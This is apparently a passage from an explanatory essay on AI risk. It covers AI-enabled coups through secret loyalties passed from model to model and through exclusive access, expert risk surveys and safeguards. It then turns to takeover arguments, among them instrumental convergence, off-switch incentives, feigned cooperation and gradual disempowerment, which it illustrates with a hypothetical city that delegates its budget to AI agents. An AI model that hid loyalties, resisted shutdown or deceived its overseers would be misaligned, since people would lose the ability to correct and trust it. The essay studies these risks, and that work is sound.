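Depending on other people also makes dictators govern badly. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that a general skilled enough to win wars could also lead a coup, so dictators tend to promote people for loyalty over talent. AI could let dictators watch their subordinates more closely or do without them.

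The most speculative step is that AI could do all this work. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a leading AI company could have the equivalent of between 5 million and 50 billion human workers by 2030. That range spans a factor of ten thousand, and all of it assumes that AI gets as much work out of each computation as a human brain does. A coup might need far less, though, since some have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

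### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

An AI workforce could end up loyal to one leader without anyone having planned a coup. Suppose an army facing the threat of war buys robots in a hurry. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle which comes first. Years later he gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out. Settling the question beforehand is hard, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law is.

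Loyalty could also be hidden. A chief executive who had replaced most of her researchers with AI could order it to make the next model secretly serve her. That model would help build its successor, and the loyalty could pass from model to model until an army bought one. In tests, audits from outside mostly missed models' hidden loyalties, while checks of the training data reliably found them, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). But the company controls the training data, so a dishonest executive could obstruct those checks.

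*AI Integrity* (2026) suggests that executives may face the greatest temptation when AI capabilities suddenly jump, and compares the danger to Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Outside researchers exposed Volkswagen's fraud by testing cars on the road, but the fraud had also required the company's engineers to take part. If AI systems did the engineers' work, there might be no human accomplices who could talk.

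A third risk factor is exclusive access to advanced AI, which could enable a coup even if the army doesn't use AI. If a few people had far better systems than everyone else, they could use them to hack into military networks, design weapons, or find legal ways around a constitution. Access could narrow within companies as well as between them. Many researchers now need the strongest models to do their jobs, but if AI took over those jobs, perhaps only the executives would still have access.

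Davidson and colleagues combine the three in an invented scenario. The head of a US government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, and no outside organisation has good enough AI to detect it. When the president tries to escalate a conflict, the project head orders the army's robots to surround the White House.

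### How a small lead could grow

Exclusive access would matter much less if rivals were always about to catch up. Whether a small lead stays small depends on the type of growth.

Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one a year behind the other. If both grow by 3% a year, the leader's economy is always 1.03 times as large as the follower's. This is exponential growth, and the ratio never changes. Now suppose that each country's output follows this formula instead:

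output = 1 / (*T* − *t*),

where *t* is the time and *T* is a fixed date for the leader and a year later for the follower. When the leader has *n* years left, the follower has *n* + 1, so the leader's output divided by the follower's is

(*n* + 1) / *n* = 1 + 1/*n*.

| Years until the leader reaches *T* | Time until its output next doubles | Leader's output compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|
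| 10 | 5 years | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 6 months | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 3 times |

The follower is never more than a year behind, yet it goes from nearly the leader's size to a third of it. The formula gives infinite output at *T*, so it can only describe growth for a while. Once the leader hit a physical limit and slowed down, the follower would catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to prevent that.

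For growth to accelerate like this, higher output would have to lead to more workers. Today it mostly doesn't, since people in rich countries don't have more children as output rises. If AI and robots could do every job, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output, and so on. That alone would give fast exponential growth. For each doubling to take less time than the last, the extra workers would also have to improve technology quickly enough.

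In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) roughly calculate how fast robots could multiply. In their example, a $100,000 robot replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. The robot works five times as many hours, so it does $250,000 worth of work a year. After running costs of $25,000 a year, it pays for itself in under six months. This assumes that the price of the work stays the same, but the price would soon fall if the number of robots doubled twice a year.

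Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) acknowledges that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth very much. One reason is that the slowest step limits the whole process. If a drug takes six years of laboratory work and four years of trials on patients, AI that did the laboratory work instantly would make development only two and a half times as fast. Discoveries also get harder to make. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Billions of AI researchers might overcome this second problem, but they would still have to wait for the results of patient trials.

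Accelerating growth alone would not let one country outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would grow faster. To pull ahead, a country would need more than half of world output and would have to stop others from copying its technology. In his essay, Davidson considers copying the most serious objection, and he is unsure whether even a determined government could prevent it.

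A coup requires a much smaller lead than that. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone will bring about three years of progress, measured at the recent pace, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a company four months ahead would have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, a 2019 model that was barely coherent. At that speed, even a three-month lag like Kimi's current one behind the best closed models could be decisive.

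### What 272 experts expect

Nobody has data on AI-enabled coups, so estimates of the danger rest on judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks, including "power centralization". The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

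The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The table gives the averages for the five most severe risks, assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards.

| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe |
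|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Power centralization came fourth, though the top four were practically tied. The experts put its chance of catastrophe at 11% with practical, cost-effective safeguards in place. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

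The 18% covers more than coups, because the study counts any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that increases inequality as power centralization. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, the collapse of democracy, or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A few companies overcharging the whole world could arguably qualify.

The experts may also be too pessimistic. They were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and the most worried specialists may have been the most likely to take part. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do. The panel disagreed especially strongly about risks with no historical record, including this one. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk take concentrated power about as seriously as cyberattacks, but weak evidence of how likely concentrated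 power is.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate is one person's guesswork fed through a simple model. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, a figure kept low mainly by the chance that the company's government would stop them.

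### Rivals, chips, courts and refusals

Competition currently makes it hard for anyone to gain exclusive access. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and open-weight models follow within months. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, but they concede that the compute needed to match any given model falls by about two-thirds each year. The bigger weakness of this objection is that rival companies have no armies, so they could help to stop a chief executive but could do little against a president whose soldiers were already loyal machines. Foreign governments have armies but would hesitate to use them against a nuclear power.

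AI also depends on things that people can cut off. A large data centre is impossible to hide, and a government that saw a company plotting could switch off the company's electricity. A ruler would be harder to stop this way, but *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that AI makes rulers dependent on its suppliers. A dictator who replaced his generals with AI would still need chips, repairs and software updates, and the people who supply them could refuse. That protection would shrink as the suppliers automated their own work.

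Courts can declare an order illegal, but they rely on others to enforce their rulings. They are also slow, as Anthropic found when it waited six months for a final ruling against the Pentagon. Still, while humans hold the weapons, a quick ruling could give hesitant officers a reason to disobey, much as de Gaulle's broadcast did.

Developers could also train AI to refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), describes how the model should behave. It lists an illegitimate seizure of power by a group of humans, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the most catastrophic outcomes. If every copy of an army's AI followed a rule against assisting such a seizure, the AI would refuse plotters more reliably than human conscripts would.

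But the copies could all fail together. Someone might deceive them with false reports that a court had approved the order, and a developer can train a version without the rule. In 2025 OpenAI described research models it had trained not to refuse requests, even unsafe ones. Refusal also makes the other half of the control problem harder, since people cannot easily correct a system that decides for itself which of their orders are legitimate.

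### Safeguards that need more than one person

Many of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would stop any one person from acting alone. In an AI company, several people would have to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and different teams would control different stages of development. Staff would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the parameters, and keep copies in several places. Outside auditors would examine the training data as well as the model. These safeguards would have to constrain even the chief executive, who can normally overrule everyone else.

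Governments have long divided their armed forces to make coups harder. They could do the same with military AI by buying it from several suppliers and dividing control of it among many officers, so that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Large operations could require approval from several people, and autonomous weapons could have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. But using several suppliers offers little protection against a loyalty hidden in one company's model if all the suppliers' robots run on that model.

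These rules would slow an army down, and a leader could demand exceptions in a war. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the rules. They hope politicians and executives will agree to them now, while none of them can be sure who would win a struggle for power. This is a sensible reason to act early, but it will not persuade someone who already expects to win.

Sharing access is harder, because the most obvious way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is to give it to very few people. Anthropic did this with Mythos, for good reasons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe. Davidson and colleagues would decide by type of ability:

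| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategy and planning | The public, in most cases |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, later others |
| AI research | Employees from many teams, and outside auditors |
| Military research | A small number, overseen by several government bodies |

The risk of a coup is highest when only one person or organisation has access to an advanced AI model. Extending access to a few independent institutions should reduce that risk considerably, while adding much less risk of misuse than a public release would. The institutions have to be independent in practice, however, because fifty customers are a weak check on a company that can cut them all off on the same evening, or on a government that can order it to.

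This is also the main argument against merging the leading American AI companies into one national project. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, but proposed funding the companies rather than merging them. A merged project could better protect its models from foreign spies and would end the race between the companies. But nobody outside it would have AI good enough to check its work. Davidson and colleagues therefore oppose a merger unless other dangers make it necessary. In that case, they want Congress, the courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

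## Gradual disempowerment and takeover: how AI systems could end up in control

In a coup carried out with AI, a person ends up in charge, however much of the work the AI does. Two other arguments describe how humans could lose control altogether. In the first, an AI system has a goal its makers got wrong and takes power from people to achieve it. In the second, people lose influence gradually, without any system seizing power, because institutions no longer need them. The arguments rest on different assumptions, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

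### Almost any goal, much the same means

Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the argument its standard form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses about what very capable machines would do.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A machine could be very intelligent in this sense and use its intelligence only to count the grains of sand on an island. There are minor exceptions, such as an intelligent machine whose goal is to be stupid, since it would soon make itself less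 intelligent.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Suppose a machine has no consciousness, fear or hatred, and its only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would calculate no more digits if someone switched it off, and fewer if someone changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, and the electricity and land they need, because they would let it calculate more digits.

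A modest goal is not necessarily safer. A machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep building better instruments to check the count, as long as its goal doesn't penalize checking.

Bostrom also warns against trusting a machine because it has behaved well so far. The pi machine might cooperate for years because cooperation gets it more computers, then stop once it could get more without people. But his thesis is about what many possible machines would have reason to do, and he lists exceptions. A machine might change its own final goal so that others would trust it in a deal, and a machine with equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by expanding.

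In what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model of AI, people specify a fixed objective and build a machine to optimise it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that this works for Go, where winning is easy to define, but that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly in the real world. Russell compares the problem to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two. The problem becomes more serious as machines become more competent, because a highly competent machine with the wrong objective might act in advance to stop anyone from interfering.

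Russell's version is more useful for judging real systems, because it concerns what engineers are likely to build rather than which minds are possible. But it fits today's language models imperfectly, since nobody writes down a single objective for them to pursue in the world. They learn their behaviour from text and feedback, so unlike the genie, they are often good at working out what a person meant. However, nobody can look up what goals, if any, a model has learned.

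### Would a machine let people switch it off?

A robot whose fixed objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (Russell, 2017). This holds even if nobody programmed the robot to value its survival.

Russell's remedy is to leave the robot unsure of its objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes three principles for such a machine: its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do.

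An example shows why uncertainty helps. A robot has a plan that it thinks has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of costing her 15. It has three options:

| Option | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Carry out the plan at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait, and let her allow the plan or switch the robot off | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

Waiting is best because she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. If *U* is what the plan is really worth to her, and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible, then

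E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The result depends on the owner knowing her own interests. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 7 − 11.5*e*, which drops below 2.5 once *e* is more than about 39%. A robot that thought its owner badly confused would have a reason to overrule her, and one that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by waiting.

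It is also unclear whose preferences count when the owner wants something that harms her neighbours. The theorem does not cover today's leading models, because their makers do not build them to be uncertain in this precise sense.

### Do the two premises fit together?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises of the takeover argument but deny that anyone can combine them. They set it out roughly like this:

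1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

In their view, "intelligence" changes meaning between the first line and the second. It first refers to general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, and then to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without ever questioning the goal.

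Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beats the best human players at Go. According to the standard argument, this machine could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. A real Go program threatens nobody because it never considers anything beyond the board. They see no reason why a machine that can think about its power supply could not also ask whether winning is worth it. People often do this. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game.

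Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent machine could evaluate whether its goal is good, but only by the standard of its current goal. A machine that maximises paperclips would consider whether switching to preserving ecosystems would produce more paperclips. It usually wouldn't, so the machine would keep its goal. It would switch in unusual cases, such as if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did. It could also know that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments without having any reason to obey them.

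Häggström admits that this reply would fail if three contested claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that anyone who knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but cannot rule it out. Someone who gave the combination a 20% chance, and thought it would make machines safe, should cut her estimate of the danger by only a fifth. Even if all three claims were true, people might not survive. If the objective truth were that only pleasure matters, a machine might replace human beings with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

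Häggström is right that a single notion of intelligence makes the argument valid. But his reply assumes a machine with one stable final goal, and he concedes that there is "a bit of circularity" in this. People don't seem to have such a goal, and models trained on what people write may not either. A model with many loose and partly conflicting tendencies might well revise them on reflection, though nobody can say in which direction. Even Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

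### What people could lose in a takeover

If AI systems gained a lot of power, people would not necessarily have less. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "power". Power-to is the ability to do things, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer gets rich, and her patients can do more as well. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek power-to, so the argument that people would be disempowered needs a further step.

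Bales distinguishes three forms this could take:

| Form | What people lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over what they do | AI systems force people to work for them |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good everyday life | AI systems take the land and energy that people need |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation | AI systems make all the decisions that shape the future |

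People could be largely disenfranchised without anyone dominating or incapacitating them. Bales, for example, imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources and living well on them while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy.

How bad the outcome is depends heavily on how broad the systems' goals are. A system that has to decide within the next minute whether to buy a particular share would gain little from taking over the world. But a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, could always use more resources, and even slight human interference would reduce how much it can make.

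Domination also requires machines to be in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to still benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Far stronger machines might have no reason to rule people, but they could still take the resources people need to live. Force is also not always the most efficient method. Countries often trade with neighbours they could attack, because wars are expensive and sometimes go wrong, and people under attack could ally with other AI systems.

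Bales ends with ten claims that bear on the danger, including that some systems will have very broad goals and that people will voluntarily give them substantial power. The danger does not require all ten to be true. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom's assumptions hold, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

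### Losing influence without a takeover

Bales's ten claims include one that people will hand over power voluntarily, which can cause trouble even if the other nine claims are false. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because these systems have always depended on people.

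Companies need people as workers, and wages make people customers worth serving. If AI does most of the work and wages fall as a share of income, companies have less reason to make what people want and more reason to supply one another. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while people's income grows from 60 to 80. People are a third richer, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of income has dropped from 60% to 8%, and their influence over what the economy produces has dropped with it. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy until 80 no longer buys the food and housing that 60 used to.

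Culture has until now depended on people to write every story and pass on every belief. This protects people slightly, because ideas that ruin those who hold them tend to spread less well. AI systems can already write and recommend most kinds of material, and they could also become much of the audience. An idea might then spread because it holds attention, or because one system passes it to another, long before anybody finds out how it affects people.

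The state depends on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If its money came from a few AI companies and software did most of the policing and paperwork, that reason would be much weaker. Some states that depend on oil revenue already show this pattern. Unlike a coup, this shift would not require anyone to plan it, and elections could continue as usual.

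The three declines can reinforce one another. Companies that depend little on workers can use their money to get laws that let them automate more, and AI-generated media can make the result seem normal. Most importantly, people usually use one system to repair another. Voters regulate companies, journalists expose ministers, and workers strike for political rights. If people's influence weakens in every system at once, they lose these means of repair.

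People might allow gradual disempowerment because each step could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that keeps a human in every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear losing ground to a rival in the same way. Direct alignment does not solve this, because disempowerment could happen even if every system did exactly what its operator wanted. This is the main difference from the takeover argument, in which reliable obedience would remove the danger.

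Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence through taxes and rules, and strengthening democratic institutions. They also want research into how to keep whole societies serving people, which is much harder to define than keeping a single model obedient.

### A city that hands over its budget

A hypothetical city of 300,000 people shows on a small scale how AI systems might gain control. The city spends $1 billion a year, and twelve analysts check the budget. The council lets AI agents draft it, and the drafts are good. A year later, the council lets the agents move money between departments during the year as needs change, which saves more money.

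The agents now make 200 changes a day. Checking each change takes half an hour, so checking them all takes 100 hours, but twelve analysts working seven hours each have only 84. Requisite variety, the capacity to deal with whatever comes up, is the first of Chin and colleagues' conditions of control to fail. No agent has misbehaved, and the council still has all its legal powers.

Sensing fails next, because the analysts can't read everything. They ask the agents for summaries, so the council ends up judging the agents by the agents' own reports. Random checks would help a lot. If 2% of the changes are faulty, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the analysts can check 150 changes in less than a day.

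Random checks are much worse at finding drift. Repaired potholes are easier to count than the good a library does, so suppose the agents shift 0.1% of the library budget to road repairs every week. Each change is tiny and easy to defend, and the loss of about 5% over a year looks like ordinary budget tightening. After ten years the libraries have lost two-fifths of their money without anyone deciding that they should.

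The city loses the power to intervene as its analysts retire and it doesn't replace them. The council can still reject the agents' budget, but someone has to write another one before the next payday. By then the agents' goals may also have diverged. For example, the police department's agent may have learned to word its requests in whatever way the budget agent approves. The council loses its ability to set goals last. It still votes on its priorities every spring, but it chooses from a list of affordable options that the agents drew up.

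Another city might lose these things in a different order. If it gave its agents a badly chosen target on the first day, the agents would have the wrong goals before anyone was short of time. In Bales's terms, the residents would be partly disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Rubbish collection might even become more reliable, which would make a protest unlikely.

This is still far from permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone does not establish that, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. This city could borrow accountants from the next one, but it would be in much more trouble if every city had done the same thing ten years earlier and no accountants were left to borrow. The city could take some fairly modest precautions. It could cap the number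 of changes at what the staff can check, compare spending with ten years ago as well as last year, and have people write one department's budget by hand every year so that somebody still knows how.

### What AI already does at AI companies

AI companies have handed more of their own work to AI than any city has. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often its agents completed research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Without help, they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

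These figures matter more than they would in an industry like insurance, because the work helps produce the next generation of AI. If people stop understanding how their company builds its models, they will find it harder to check those models. A success rate that doubles in seven months also leaves little time to build the capacity to check them.

The figures do not show that the agents are in charge of anything. People chose the tasks, and they probably held back the ones they expected to go badly. Agents with a 46% success rate would also still need supervision. If a project needed five such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the failures, all five would succeed only about 2% of the time, assuming that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. For now, researchers decide what is worth doing and deal with the failures. The success rate doesn't measure how carefully they read the work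 that seems to have succeeded.

Some models have also reasoned, unprompted, about how training will change them. This looks like the beginning of what Bostrom predicted, since a system can only protect its goals from change if it can recognise that a change is coming. It is evidence that models can have such thoughts, which was reasonable to doubt in 2012. But it is weak evidence of a lasting goal, because a model may contradict itself from one conversation to the next. It also doesn't show that a model could defeat its developers if it tried.

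### The sceptics

Experts disagree about takeover as much as philosophers do. Bales notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". The other two winners, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, take it seriously.

Other sceptics think the real issue is the people in charge. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued for years that talk of superintelligence distracts from what companies and governments already do with AI, such as monitoring workers and replacing them even where the gain in productivity is small. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues that machines get their goals from people, and that when a machine does something unwanted, people can correct it, as they have with other technologies.

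Mueller's first point is true but does not refute Russell, who also assumes that people supply the goals and adds only that they will get them wrong. Mueller's second point holds as long as someone notices the fault and can still act. In the invented city, that stopped being true while the machines were behaving quite well. Acemoglu's view fits the gradual argument better than it may seem to, because managers and ministers would make nearly every decision that led to gradual disempowerment, and his preferred remedy, steering technology towards helping workers, would slow it down. He and Kulveit's group differ mainly over how free those managers are. If anyone who keeps people involved in decisions loses out to competitors, replacing the people in charge will not be enough.

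In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to hand over important decisions only after a system has proved itself on smaller ones, so a machine that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail at minor tasks long before anyone let it run a factory. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, using methods such as audits and limits on what a system can access.

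Their point about minor errands is a good answer to the crudest takeover stories, but it is less convincing against a system that behaves well on small tasks in order to be given bigger ones. Their forecast of slow change looks sound for hospitals but much less so for software, where AI took over most of the coding at leading companies within a few years. A slow transition gives people time to notice and respond, but it doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which requires only that each step seem worth taking.

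Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let gradual disempowerment happen. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for treating technology as a force that pushes society along. He writes that their feedback loops all make matters worse and none slows the process. In the past, he argues, people who saw a threat organised against it. Their beliefs can matter as much as the facts, just as a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, causing serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology is ready. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

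In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them. This gives some support to Jedlička, who says the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance. But such resistance depends on votes, strikes and the threat of disorder, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to lose force as the state and employers come to need people less. His objection is therefore strong for the next few years but weaker for a time when most work no longer needs people. If he is right, a smooth, gradual loss of influence is less likely and a turbulent period more likely. He doesn't promise that the conflict would end well, but there is some chance that people would keep their influence.

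### Is complete control always good?

In a 2022 paper on what he called a new control problem, the philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned an assumption that nearly everyone in this debate makes, that more human control over AI is better. Self-control is usually a virtue, but complete control over another person is slavery. Nyholm argues that the more a robot resembles a human being, the more troubling it is to want complete control over it, at least because of what that wish represents. Control over an AI system that works more like an extension of its user could count as a kind of self-control, and he sees nothing wrong with that.

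In reply, Vacek (2023) defended a middle position, which Chin and colleagues summarise as limited yet considerable control. The position seems sensible for practical reasons too, since a model that always obeyed its owner would help that owner seize power.

How much control people should keep also depends on whether AI systems have interests that count morally, which nobody knows. Bales considers a future society in which they do and greatly outnumber people. It might then be just for AI systems to have most of the say. He adds that this would not make such a society desirable to aim for while people are still deciding whether to create those systems.
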